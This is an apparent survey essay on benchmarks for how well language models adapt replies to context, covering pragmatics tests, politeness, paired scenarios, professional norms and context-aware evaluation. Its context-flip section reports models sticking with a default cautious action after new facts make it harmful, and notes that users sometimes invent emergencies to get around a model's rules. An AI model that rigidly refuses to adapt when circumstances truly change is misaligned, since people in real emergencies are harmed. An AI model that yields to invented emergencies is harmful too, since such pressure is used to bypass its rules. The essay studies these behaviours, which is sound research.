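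Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, ask a model to write John's reply when Bob, who has just given a presentation, asks him how it was. They tell the model what John really thought and whether he wants to be informative, kind or both.

A model could do well on the first two items and still respond inappropriately. After working out that Nate's wife wants the garbage taken out, it would still have to choose a reply. "Sure", a joke and an apology for forgetting yesterday would all show that Nate had understood, but which one fits depends on facts the item leaves out, such as whether the couple have just had an argument.

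### Understanding what people mean

Hu and colleagues compared models with 374 people on seven kinds of expert-written items. The largest models did well overall but were weakest on humour, irony and broken conversational maxims. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the best at the time, chose the right punchline for a joke only 55 percent of the time. *PUB*, a larger benchmark from early 2024, still found models below human level.

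Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, have since tested newer models on 165 items from the same collection. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97.5 percent across the seven kinds and got every joke right. The test is now close to solved, so it can no longer do much to separate the best models. Some recent writing is out of date on this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes scores as well below human performance, citing *PUB*.

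Cao and colleagues also wrote harder items based on longer dialogue from two sitcoms, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. All eight models they tested did worse on these than on the short items. They conclude that strong results in one setting may not carry over to another. This is fair, but the best model still did well compared with people.

| Percent correct | Gemini-3.5-Flash, short items | Gemini-3.5-Flash, sitcom dialogue | Native speakers, sitcom dialogue |
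|---|---|---|---|
| English humour | 100 | 78 | 66 |
| English irony | 97 | 95 | 85 |
| English maxims | 98 | 87 | 79 |
| Chinese humour | 100 | 85 | 67 |
| Chinese irony | 96 | 95 | 90 |
| Chinese maxims | 92 | 90 | 91 |

Gemini scored higher than the native speakers on five of the six sets, but the comparison is rough because there were only ten speakers for each language. The humour scores are also hard to interpret, because the "right" ending is the one that the scriptwriters used. Native speakers chose a different ending about a third of the time, perhaps because they found it funnier. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names to make the scenes harder to recognise, but they kept the wording, and the scripts may have been in a model's training data.

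On other tests, people still do better than models. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking recognised 81 percent of conversational implicatures in synthetic examples, compared with 91 percent for people. On naturally occurring examples, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60 percent, compared with 78 percent for people.

High scores can also have little to do with understanding. The same study included items testing whether models recognize that "some" usually implies "not all," as in "Some of the students passed." Two models answered all of these items correctly without seeing the utterance they were supposed to interpret. Hu and colleagues had already found that older models still scored reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception, when the words of the story were in random order.

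*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) makes models use the context by keeping a question's wording the same and changing the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is an order when a stern father says it to a daughter who is playing a game, but when a panicked student says it to her classmates, it is a confession that she hasn't done hers. On 400 hard items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 percent and people averaged 88 percent. Some of this gap comes from how the items were chosen. Arai and Ren used GPT-4o to write the scenarios and their intended meanings, and they picked the hard items partly because people disagreed with GPT-4o about them. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest models.

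### Recognising mock politeness

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has 100 dialogues, about 60 from television and interviews and about 40 simulated. They tested six models on it, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With only basic instructions, the models' accuracy ranged from 72 to 86 percent. The highest score was 91 percent, by ByteDance's Doubao when the prompt defined the three categories. The lowest was 70 percent, by GPT-5.1 when the prompt included one example of each category. Without the examples, GPT-5.1 scored 81 percent. Zhang and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Kimi K2, and found that it often mistook mock politeness for genuine politeness, though less often when the prompt included the definitions.

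This kind of mistake would matter in an assistant. If the daughter answered the dense reply with "Wonderful, that's really cheered me up", an assistant that took this literally might give her more figures.

With 100 items, a score near 85 percent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, larger than many of the differences between the models. Zhang and colleagues give no human score for comparison, and at least one label is debatable. In that item, an interviewer asks an actor who hopes to make a film whether he would mind playing someone ugly. The actor laughs and says of course not, and the interviewer says that's great. The benchmark labels the exchange mock politeness, but it could also be read as friendly teasing, so a model that called it polite would lose a point for a reasonable answer.

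### Does the message suit the relationship?

An older dataset, from *Your spouse needs professional help* by Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), comes closer to measuring fit because it tests whether a message suits the relationship between two people. For example, "You're so grown up now!" is fine from a grandparent but not from a student to a teacher. The researchers listed 49 relationships and collected 12,236 judgments on 5,299 messages, some written by the annotators and some taken from Reddit. Annotators first decided whether anyone in that relationship would plausibly say the message. If so, they judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

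Two annotators who rated a shared sample agreed only moderately about appropriateness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement). Many of their disagreements arose because they had read the same message differently. After they discussed the disagreements, settled what the messages meant and revised their ratings, alpha was 0.92. The revised ratings were not independent, but the discussion suggests that people may disagree less about what is appropriate than about what someone meant.

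Jurgens and colleagues trained several small models on the judgments. The best reached an F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.40 for random guessing. Of the messages it flagged, 67 percent were inappropriate, and it caught 74 percent of all the inappropriate messages. F1 combines these two rates. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored 0.16 because it rates only the words and gives the same answer for every relationship. Jurgens and colleagues then ran their best model on 47,801 lines of film dialogue. Based on its predictions, about 19 percent of the lines that suited the characters who spoke them would be inappropriate in some other relationship. This estimate depends on the model's accuracy, and film dialogue differs somewhat from ordinary speech.

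The models are now out of date, but the design is still useful. It specifies the participants, one of the entries in Hymes's grid, and varies them while keeping the words the same. But its definition of inappropriate is too narrow for an assistant. The medical student who asked for survival rates and got condolences would probably not be offended or uncomfortable, but would be no better informed. The definition is also too broad, because any honest answer will upset the daughter, including the one that suits her best.

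### Writing a polite reply

Zhao and Hawkins tested production with both fixed answers and free writing. In their scenarios, which come from a 2020 study by Erica Yoon and colleagues, someone asks for an opinion on a performance or a piece of work. Each scenario gives the speaker's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and usually the speaker's goal, which is to be informative, kind or both.

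When the answers were fixed, the model chose from eight, each combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with those of the people in the 2020 study, where 1 would mean the same order of preference. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.11. When the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind about poor work, people tended to say that it "wasn't terrible", and the larger models did too. But when the speaker wanted only to be informative, people often chose "It was bad", while models sometimes still chose a softer answer.

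In the free-writing test, 156 people and three models wrote their own replies, and 156 evaluators compared them in pairs. The evaluators preferred the model's reply 66 percent of the time. Zhao and Hawkins also sorted the replies by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies, using two language models to label them and correcting the labels by hand. People hedged less when they liked the work, but the models kept using a lot of negative politeness, such as hedging and indirect phrasing, even when the speaker had loved the work.

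Zhao and Hawkins call this a fundamental misalignment with the way people communicate. They worry that listeners may take hedged praise for faint praise, but they didn't test this. Their evaluators preferred the models' replies, so the two measures conflict. Hymes asked separately whether an utterance is appropriate and whether people actually say it, and a reply that few people would write may still be a good one.

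Zhao and Hawkins suspect that the evaluators ignored the scenario and picked whatever sounded nicer. That could be only part of the explanation, because the evaluators paid some attention to the scenario. When they compared two replies from the same source, they favoured the one written for the speaker's stated goal about 66 percent of the time when people wrote the replies and 75 percent when models did. The person who had just given the presentation might mind the hedging more than the evaluators did. The models in both tests date from 2024, and newer ones may hedge less.

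The free replies also show how little the fixed answers covered. Of the 1,248 replies that people and models wrote, only 35 softened a verdict by negating an adjective, the method the multiple-choice test examined. In low-rating scenarios, models often gave a compliment and then a suggestion, a combination that none of the eight fixed answers included.

### The problem with one right answer

Suppose someone turned the cancer question into a multiple-choice item. A woman whose father was diagnosed yesterday asks an assistant how long people with stage 4 pancreatic cancer live, and the options include the dense answer and the brief one. A capable model would probably pick the brief one, but the item's author has already done the hard part by choosing the fact about her that matters and giving it to the model. In a real conversation, the assistant would see only the question and would have to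 allow for the possibility that the person asking was a relative. The author has also decided which answer suits her, so the model only has to match the answer key, and the item measures correctness instead of fit.

Arai and Ren required each context to contain enough information to settle the meaning, and they kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed. This is sensible for a test of comprehension, since an item that people can't agree on makes a poor question. A test of appropriateness built the same way would lose many of the cases that are difficult for an assistant, such as deciding how much to tell a relative who hasn't said what she wants to know.

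*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset built around the fact that several replies are often appropriate. In one example, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other might admit to having been lazy lately, or might ask, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies are appropriate, but the first is frank and the second is playful. The model being tested has to explain why a speaker might prefer each one. This task doesn't require deciding which reply is better, though GPT-4.1 then scores the explanations against reference explanations.

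Letting models write freely doesn't remove the problem either, if their replies are scored against a particular expected reply. *Is the Pope Catholic?* (Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) took situations from Hu and colleagues and had models reply in their own words. In one situation, Kelly says that she has a list of a million books to read over the summer. GPT-4 checked whether each reply was closer to one that fits Kelly's real meaning, such as "That sounds like a great plan", or to one that takes her literally, such as "That's quite an ambitious reading list". But a friend could easily say the second to play along with the joke. The five open models got only 50 to 55 percent right on average, and some of the replies marked wrong may have been appropriate.

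The case for comprehension tests is that an assistant usually has to understand people before it can answer them well. If it mistakes the daughter's sarcasm for thanks, its next reply will probably be wrong too. Similarly, Jurgens and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed on what was appropriate once they agreed on what the message meant.

An assistant can sometimes respond appropriately without understanding what someone wants, by asking or by making an offer, as the brief answer does. Understanding also doesn't guarantee a good reply. When Yerukola and colleagues told the models what the speaker meant, the best model still got only 75 percent of its replies right by their measure. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) likewise found that judging an utterance correctly doesn't reliably predict producing a good one, though some of the largest models did both well.

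Comprehension is also much easier to test. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale, for example "early winter" for a point about three-quarters of the way from hot to cold. Researchers can score a listener's guess by comparing it with the number. A clue has no right answer, so they have to recruit people to guess from it. Scoring an assistant's reply to the daughter would be harder still, because there is no hidden number and the raters would have to imagine her situation.

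A developer learns more from a low score on a comprehension test than from a high one. A model that can't tell what Nate's wife wants is unlikely to give her a good answer, and a developer can find this out with a few hundred cheap items before paying for human ratings. A model that gets nearly all the items right may still hedge its praise or recite survival figures to a frightened relative. The best models now score this well on the older tests, so a developer choosing between them would learn more by collecting their replies and asking people who know the situation to judge them.

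## How can a test tell good adaptation from inconsistency?

A single good reply doesn't show that an assistant took the situation into account. If the daughter gets the brief answer about pancreatic cancer, the model may have allowed for the chance that she was a relative, or it may give everyone the brief answer. To find out, a tester can ask the same question twice, once with a line saying that the user's father was diagnosed yesterday and once with a line saying that the user is revising for a medical exam, and compare the replies. A paired scenario is two versions of a situation that differ in one feature.

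The reply should change with those two lines because they change who is asking. But a different reply isn't always a good sign. If the lines instead said whether the daughter was using her phone or her laptop, the reply should stay much the same. A model that gave her the brief answer on one and the dense answer on the other would be inconsistent.

### Two rates instead of one

A test therefore needs both norm-changing and norm-preserving pairs, scored separately. The adaptation rate is the share of norm-changing pairs in which the model changes its response to suit each version. The invariance rate is the share of norm-preserving pairs in which its response stays the same in the respects that matter.

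Suppose a test has 10 norm-changing pairs and 10 norm-preserving ones. A model that never changes its response fails all the norm-changing pairs and passes all the norm-preserving ones, so its pass rates are 0 and 100 percent, which average to 50 percent. A model that always changes its response, and changes it well when a change is due, has pass rates of 100 and 0 percent and the same average. A developer who saw only the average couldn't tell the rigid model from the erratic one. A single score is even more misleading when the mix of pairs is uneven. With 2 norm-changing pairs and 18 norm-preserving ones, the model that never changes its response would pass 90 percent of the test.

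The tester also has to know which response each version calls for, because counting changes doesn't show whether the responses are right. A model that gave the student the brief answer and the daughter the dense one would have changed its response but been wrong both times. It would also have been wrong, though consistent, if it gave the daughter the dense answer on both her devices.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) uses two scores of this sort to test how models treat social groups. In half of its questions, the right answer treats the groups differently, as some US laws allow, and in the other half it treats them the same. The first score is the share of questions in the first half where the model identifies the difference correctly. The second is the share of the model's distinctions that it was right to draw, so unlike an invariance rate, it depends on the mix of questions.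 Each benchmark has 2,000 questions, but some cover far fewer situations. For example, the researchers found 66 legally permitted forms of discrimination and reworded each about 15 times.

A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs by chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured this by having four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Rerunning the same post changed the verdict 4 to 13 percent of the time. Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 percent, which chance doesn't explain.

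A model that contradicts itself on a tenth of reruns will fail about a tenth of norm-preserving pairs even if the changed feature has no effect on it. Testers can allow for this by running each version several times. They also have to check that changes meant to preserve the norm actually do. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that the underlying conflict was intact in all of them, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that a new point of view may lead a model to infer a different social situation.

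Other work also finds that models react to changes that shouldn't matter. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) varied only the uninformative text around a sentence, and this affected the output of every model tested. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), nearly all models often changed their answers, as they should, when the researchers altered the input strongly. But many also changed more than 20 percent of their answers after alterations of zero strength, which a test that measured only the adaptation rate would have missed.

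### Professional norms as an answer key

In *CONTEXTADAPT*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) test both adaptation and invariance, using the written rules of four professions to decide which response is right. They reviewed 45 professional codes and regulatory documents and kept 24, including the American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics and the UK's Civil Service Code. From these they worked out what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. The same value can require different conduct in different professions. A doctor who believes a disclosure would itself seriously harm a patient may withhold it for a time, after consulting colleagues and recording the reasons. A lawyer must never knowingly mislead a court, but has no equivalent duty to volunteer unwelcome truths to a client.

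The main dataset has 107 scenarios. Eighty test a profession's default rule, 24 test documented exceptions, and three concern contested norms and don't count towards the score. In one group of exceptions, a solicitor has to decide whether to act without a client's instructions. If the client is unconscious in hospital and a filing that nobody could object to is due today, the solicitor should file. If the client has only missed two calls and there is no deadline, the solicitor should keep trying to reach them.

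Twelve models answered each scenario ten times, saying what they would do as the professional. Three LLM judges then compared each response with the action that the documents supported, scoring it 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match or a hedge, and 0 for a mismatch. The response's final score was the median of the three. The models averaged 95.9 percent, ranging from 90.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

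As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi acknowledge, this average alone isn't evidence of good adaptation. A model that always told the truth, kept secrets and respected people's choices would probably do well on the default rules, which make up most of the test. The exceptions are more informative. In 3.5 percent of the relevant responses, models kept to the default rule when an exception applied, and in 1.3 percent they invoked an exception whose conditions weren't met. Both figures are low, but they come from only 24 scenarios.

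The judges also classified the reason each model gave. The share of responses that cited the right professional norm ranged from 25.6 percent for Gemma 2 27B to 76.9 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Most of the other responses cited a general value, such as honesty, without mentioning the profession's rules, and this reasoning might lead a model wrong where a profession departs from the general rule. But Gemma 2 27B, which cited the right norm least often, still scored 95.9 percent on its actions, the same as the average. A good response may also not need to cite the norm. A patient who asks about an operation wants to know what will happen to her, and citing professional guidance could make the answer colder.

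### What happened when the stakes changed

A second dataset varies three features of 18 situations: whether the text names the profession, whether the model decides or advises, and whether the stakes are high or low. Each feature has two settings, which gives 144 scenarios. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote the high-stakes and low-stakes versions so that the same rule applied to both. For example, if a confidentiality rule allowed disclosure only to prevent serious harm, either both versions or neither had to involve a risk of serious harm.

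Naming the profession and changing the model's role each shifted scores by about one percentage point. Stakes made a difference of 10.3 points, with models scoring 93.7 percent when the stakes were high and 83.4 percent when they were low. The largest effect was on honesty in medicine, where Llama 3.1 70B fell from 100 percent at high stakes to 8.8 percent at low stakes, meaning it was rarely candid when the consequences of leaving something out seemed minor. A much newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell from 100 to 19.7 percent on honesty in law.

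Ten of the 12 models did worse on medical confidentiality when the stakes were high. By the judges' scoring, Gemma 3 27B kept the patient's secret in 92.5 percent of low-stakes responses but only 30 percent of high-stakes ones. A tendency to disclose more as a situation becomes more serious could explain both results, since it would make models look more honest and less discreet. A test of honesty alone would have made it look as though high stakes improve a model's judgment.

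Comparing averages can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a model is right only at high stakes in half of the situations and only at low stakes in the other half. The gap between its averages would be zero, but it would fail every pair. The small effects of naming the profession and changing the role are therefore weaker evidence of stability than a pair-by-pair invariance rate would be.

One of the largest effects depended on who did the scoring. It concerned confidentiality in national security, where the duty is to protect classified information, sources and methods. By the panel's scores, the models did 78.3 points worse when the stakes were low:

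| Percent appropriate | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of three judges | 88.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite alone | 83.4 | 9.5 |
| Command A alone | 98.5 | 2.7 |

Because the panel uses the middle score, any two judges who agree set the panel's score. Gemini and Command A rejected nearly all the low-stakes responses, so the panel did too, although GPT-5.6 Luna accepted most of them. The models' behaviour is the same in every row of the table. Whether it includes a dramatic failure depends on which judges read the responses correctly, and no person scored the responses to check. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat this result as only illustrative. The overall stakes gap is more reliable, since it stayed between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever judge they used.

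No doctor, lawyer, financial adviser or security professional checked the norms or the scenarios. This matters most for the low-stakes cases. A practising doctor might say that some omissions are too trivial to mention. A model that stayed silent about them would then have adapted correctly, but the test would have marked it wrong. The gap between high-stakes and low-stakes results shows that models respond to how serious a case is. Calling that a mistake requires trusting two researchers' reading of 24 documents, most of them from the UK, the US and international bodies.

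### When new facts reverse the right choice

In some norm-changing pairs, the second version contains a fact that makes the first answer dangerous. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, call testing with such pairs context-flip evaluation. In one of their examples, a lockdown drill has locked a building's stairwells for ten minutes, and the cautious choice is to let the drill finish. In the second version, a smoke alarm goes off on the 14th floor and people are trapped behind the locked doors. The possible actions are the same, but the right one is now to release the locks.

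For their main test, the researchers took 351 multiple-choice items from PacifAIst, a benchmark of dilemmas for AI systems, such as whether to protect themselves or a person, and how to share a scarce resource. For each item, a language model wrote an update that reversed the right answer. Two people checked 88 of the updates and found 83 valid. As a comparison, the researchers made similar updates for 200 items from two tests of everyday common sense.

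The study measured persistence, the share of a model's initially correct answers that stayed the same after the update. Across 12 models, persistence averaged 32.4 percent on the safety items and 15.1 percent on the commonsense items, and it was higher on the safety items for every model. Accuracy before the update did little to predict persistence in dilemmas about scarce resources. Every model initially chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but persistence ranged from 13.7 percent for Qwen3-32B to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

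Misunderstanding the update explains only some of the cases in which models stick with the original action. Choi and Kwon asked three models what would happen if someone took that action after the update. When a model had stuck with the original action, it still predicted the harm correctly 84.7 percent of the time. When models explained their choices at length, most of the failures involved rejecting the new action regardless of the circumstances.

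Some persistence may be reasonable distrust. Users sometimes invent emergencies to get around a model's rules, so an assistant has reason to doubt a sudden claim that the usual safe action has become harmful. In a follow-up with seven models, labelling the update "unverified" raised average persistence from 25 to 44.4 percent, while labelling it "verified" lowered persistence slightly, to 22.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 persisted on 43.8 percent of the safety items, and in many of the failures it wrote about at length, it treated the update as a trick. But it never persisted in 24 hand-written cases (including the one with the locked stairwells), where the new information came from alarms, sensors and monitoring systems. The two sets of items differ in other ways too, but how much a model adapts seems to depend partly on where new information comes from.

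The safety items may also have been harder or more serious than the commonsense ones. Choi and Kwon compared 73 pairs of safety and non-safety scenarios of similar form and length on four models and found a smaller gap of 11.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B accounted for most of it, and Qwen3-32B showed no gap.

Every update in the main test should change the answer, so the test measures only adaptation. A model that dropped its first answer whenever it received an update would have a persistence rate of zero, which looks perfect. A tester could catch such a model by adding updates that should not change the answer, such as a report during the drill that a light has failed on the 14th floor.

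### From questionnaires to situations

Few everyday situations have a professional code or a smoke alarm to settle what is right, so Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked people what they thought was right. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, their work at Google Research, uses situational judgment tests, a method from psychology in which the test-taker reads about a realistic situation and answers what someone should do.

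The researchers began with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned each statement into a piece of advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became advice that a person who is upset at someone should try to see the other side. They dropped statements that made no sense as advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", which left 155. For each of these, a language model wrote 16 scenarios, each a short request for help with a dilemma in which one action followed the advice and the other went against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers gave them 100 scenarios with the wrong statements attached. The checkers rejected 87 percent of these, compared with 8 percent normally.

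For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 then chose the better action. The researchers counted a choice as the consensus if at least 80 percent made it. The 25 models answered in free text but had to recommend one action, which an LLM judge then identified.

The strongest models nearly always matched the raters' judgment when all ten agreed, but only about 80 to 85 percent of the time when agreement was between 80 and 90 percent. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance. Some of the disagreement between models and raters probably comes from having so few raters. If the wider public were evenly split on a dilemma, ten randomly chosen people would still divide eight to two or more lopsidedly about 11 percent of the time, so a model can disagree with the recorded consensus without disagreeing with most people.

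In one scenario, a manager whose team fears layoffs is just as frightened as they are, and asks whether to admit it or stay outwardly calm. Of the people asked, 90 percent favoured hiding the fear. Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it because vulnerability builds trust. *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026), Google Research's summary of the work, reports that models tend to encourage emotional openness at work where people recommend composure.

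Such advice might suit a conversation with a close friend, so the tendency could be a failure to adapt to the workplace. The test can't confirm this, because its scenarios aren't matched pairs. The 16 scenarios that come from one statement differ in who is involved, what has happened and what is at risk, so nobody can tell which feature a model responded to or missed. A paired version would keep the manager's fear and change the listener from the team to a friend. It would also need a change that shouldn't affect the advice, such as a different team size.

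Requiring the model to choose one action also rules out some good advice. The manager could acknowledge that the news is worrying, without describing the depth of the fear, and tell the team what will happen next. Many experienced managers would probably do something like this, but a model's suggestion to do so would have had to be forced into one of the two categories or marked as neutral.

### Testing how a response says something

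These tests mostly score what a model does or recommends. In one ContextAdapt scenario, a patient asks a doctor whether an operation will affect their ability to do a physically demanding job they love. The evidence suggests that it will, and the test's reference is a direct, candid answer. A doctor could match it by saying "Yes, you should start looking for other work", or by explaining how much strength the patient was likely to lose and asking which parts of the job mattered most to them. Both answers to the cancer question would pass a similar test of honesty, no matter who had asked.

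A candid answer can also be inappropriate because of its length or timing, for example if it runs to three pages or comes while the patient is still waking from an anaesthetic. The context-flip test can't detect either problem because the model only picks an option from a list. Taubenfeld and colleagues collected free-form replies but scored only the recommended action. They note that a good reply should ideally acknowledge the case for the other option and express uncertainty where appropriate, but they leave this for later work.

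Testers often measure the action a reply recommends because actions are easier to score. When Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions about which action a reply recommended, they agreed with all of them. In the main ContextAdapt dataset, pairs of judges gave the same verdict on a model's action at least 90 percent of the time, but agreed on its type of justification only 56 to 69 percent of the time, and tone may be even harder to score.

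Two recent benchmarks show that tests can still cover style. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a memory of each user's preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis, bold text or the nickname "Rambo". The models then wrote to people like a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. For instance, a letter about a tax discrepancy can include bold text but not jokes.

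The benchmark measures how often a model applies the preferences that suit the message and how often it applies those that don't. A model that ignores the recipient will apply both at about the same rate. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7 percent of the suitable preferences and 86.5 percent of the unsuitable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 did best, applying 87.3 percent of the suitable preferences and 41 percent of the unsuitable ones. When the researchers told Gemini to use only the preferences that fitted the task, it applied 84.9 percent of the suitable ones and 12.8 percent of the unsuitable ones, so it could evidently tell them apart but didn't do so unprompted.

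All the messages in the benchmark are formal, so a model that never used jokes or emojis for anyone would probably score well. The test would be stronger if some messages were to friends, where the model should use jokes. Yoon and colleagues also left out preferences on which judgments might vary, which are the ones an assistant is most likely to get wrong.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests whether a model can pick up a group's style without being told about it. The model reads a group chat whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering yes-or-no questions in one word, or responding to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. It then writes the next message. With ordinary instructions, eight models followed the norm in 33 percent of scenarios on average. When the prompt mentioned that there might be a local pattern, the average rose to 46 percent,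 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84 percent. The benchmark has only 38 scenarios and one LLM judge. The researchers also removed scenarios in which an earlier Gemini model followed the norm without seeing any examples of it, so the results provide little evidence about whether models know when to keep their usual manner.

A paired test of the cancer question could borrow from both benchmarks. For each reply, a scorer would count the survival figures and record whether the reply acknowledged the father's illness and whether it offered to say more. All three results should change when the student asks instead of the daughter, but stay the same when a son asks instead.

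## What changes when evaluators know who is asking and why?

A paired scenario gives the model information about who is asking. Most people who use an assistant don't provide this, and the evaluator who scores the reply usually doesn't have it either. An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that suits a healthy adult may be wrong for someone with high blood pressure. Researchers call such a question underspecified because the right answer depends on facts that aren't in the question.

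Leibo and colleagues think chatbots behave inappropriately mainly because they lack context. A chatbot can't tell who is typing, what they want, or even whether it is addressing one person or a crowd, so its safest course is to be bland. Their argument is about the model, but two of their examples show evaluators with the same problem, judging words without knowing who is speaking to whom. Automated systems and human moderators both flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts, and toxicity detectors give high scores to the playful insults that drag queens exchange.

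A context-blind evaluation gives the evaluator only the question and the response, while a context-aware one adds facts about the user and the situation. Two studies have compared them directly, one on everyday queries and the other on advice about health and money.

### Adding the missing facts

The coffee question comes from *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare models. It labelled 76 percent open-ended, 19 percent subjective and 18 percent incomplete (for example, "What is the best team in the league?"), and a query could have several labels. An open-ended query doesn't always need more context, so a stricter count is more useful. When three models checked each query, all three labelled 1,881 of them, just over half, as needing context.

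As context for each of these queries, the models wrote about nine follow-up questions with possible answers. Someone making a pumpkin pie might have to say whether they avoid gluten, how many people they are feeding and how long they have. People who checked a sample considered about 76 percent of the questions important and 90 percent of the answer sets realistic. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question to make a consistent imaginary user.

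Evaluators compared responses from two models and picked the better one or declared a tie. They did this under three conditions: nobody had context, only the evaluators had it, or both the evaluators and the models that wrote the responses had it. Five LLM judges evaluated each pair of models on the full set, and three people judged each of 100 queries per pair and condition. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, with ties making up the rest.

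| Percent of queries won | GPT-4o, human evaluators | Gemini, human evaluators | GPT-4o, LLM judges | Gemini, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has context | 40 | 49 | 39 | 53 |
| Evaluators have context | 41 | 51 | 54 | 46 |
| Evaluators and models have context | 53 | 33 | 68 | 32 |

Both models date from 2024, so this ranking is a poor basis for choosing an assistant. The results are still useful because the ranking reversed at different points for people and LLM judges. The judges switched to GPT-4o as soon as they had the context, even though the models had still written their responses without it. People preferred Gemini until the models had the context too. For people, the reversal mainly suggests that GPT-4o was better at using information about the user. Gemini's initial lead among people was only about seven queries, which could be chance.

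People changed their preference in one of the other two pairs of models, Gemma-2-27B and Jamba-1.5-Large, again only when the models had context. They preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 405B in all three conditions.

Context also made evaluators agree more. When only the evaluators had it, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among LLM judges and by 3 to 5 points among people. When the models writing the responses had it too, agreement rose by 3 to 11 points among LLM judges and by 3 to 9 points among people. All the gains for LLM judges were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was. Agreement means the share of evaluators who chose the most popular option, which can be high even when evaluators agree little. Three people choosing at random between two responses and a tie would average 63 percent. The human evaluators averaged 66 to 71 percent without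 context and 74 to 76 percent when both they and the models had it.

Evaluators also explained their choices, and the share of reasons based on style was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when they had context. Malaviya and colleagues see this as an improvement, since a rater who doesn't know what the user needs may choose the response that looks nicer. But they count tone and length as style, and both matter a great deal to whether an answer suits the daughter who asked about pancreatic cancer. If a rater preferred the brief answer because it was gentle, that reason would have counted as superficial.

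The procedure may have produced some of these effects. In the context-aware conditions, raters first judged whether each response met each of the user's stated needs before choosing between the responses. This gave all of them the same checklist and directed their attention to content. Giving some raters a short description of the user without the checklist would show how much of the gain comes from knowing who is asking.

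Malaviya and colleagues also used context to find out which users a model's default responses suit. Gemini-1.5-Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's responses were to different kinds of user, and gave higher ratings for Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people. Human raters did the same for 75 queries, and the rank correlation between their ratings and Gemini's was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income. The income finding therefore depends largely on one model's ratings.

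### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison with advice that could hurt someone. They wrote 48 questions about health and money, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. The questions were based on Reddit posts but included no personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several difficulties at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

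OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for the client in a profile. It estimated how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the response guarded against it, and combined these into an overall score. On this scale 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. These are the averages for GPT-5's responses:

| Questions | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
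|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Finance | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The other two models show much the same pattern. The responses are identical across each row, so the differences can only come from the judge's information and instructions. The scale measures harmlessness rather than fit to context, though the two overlap in personal advice.

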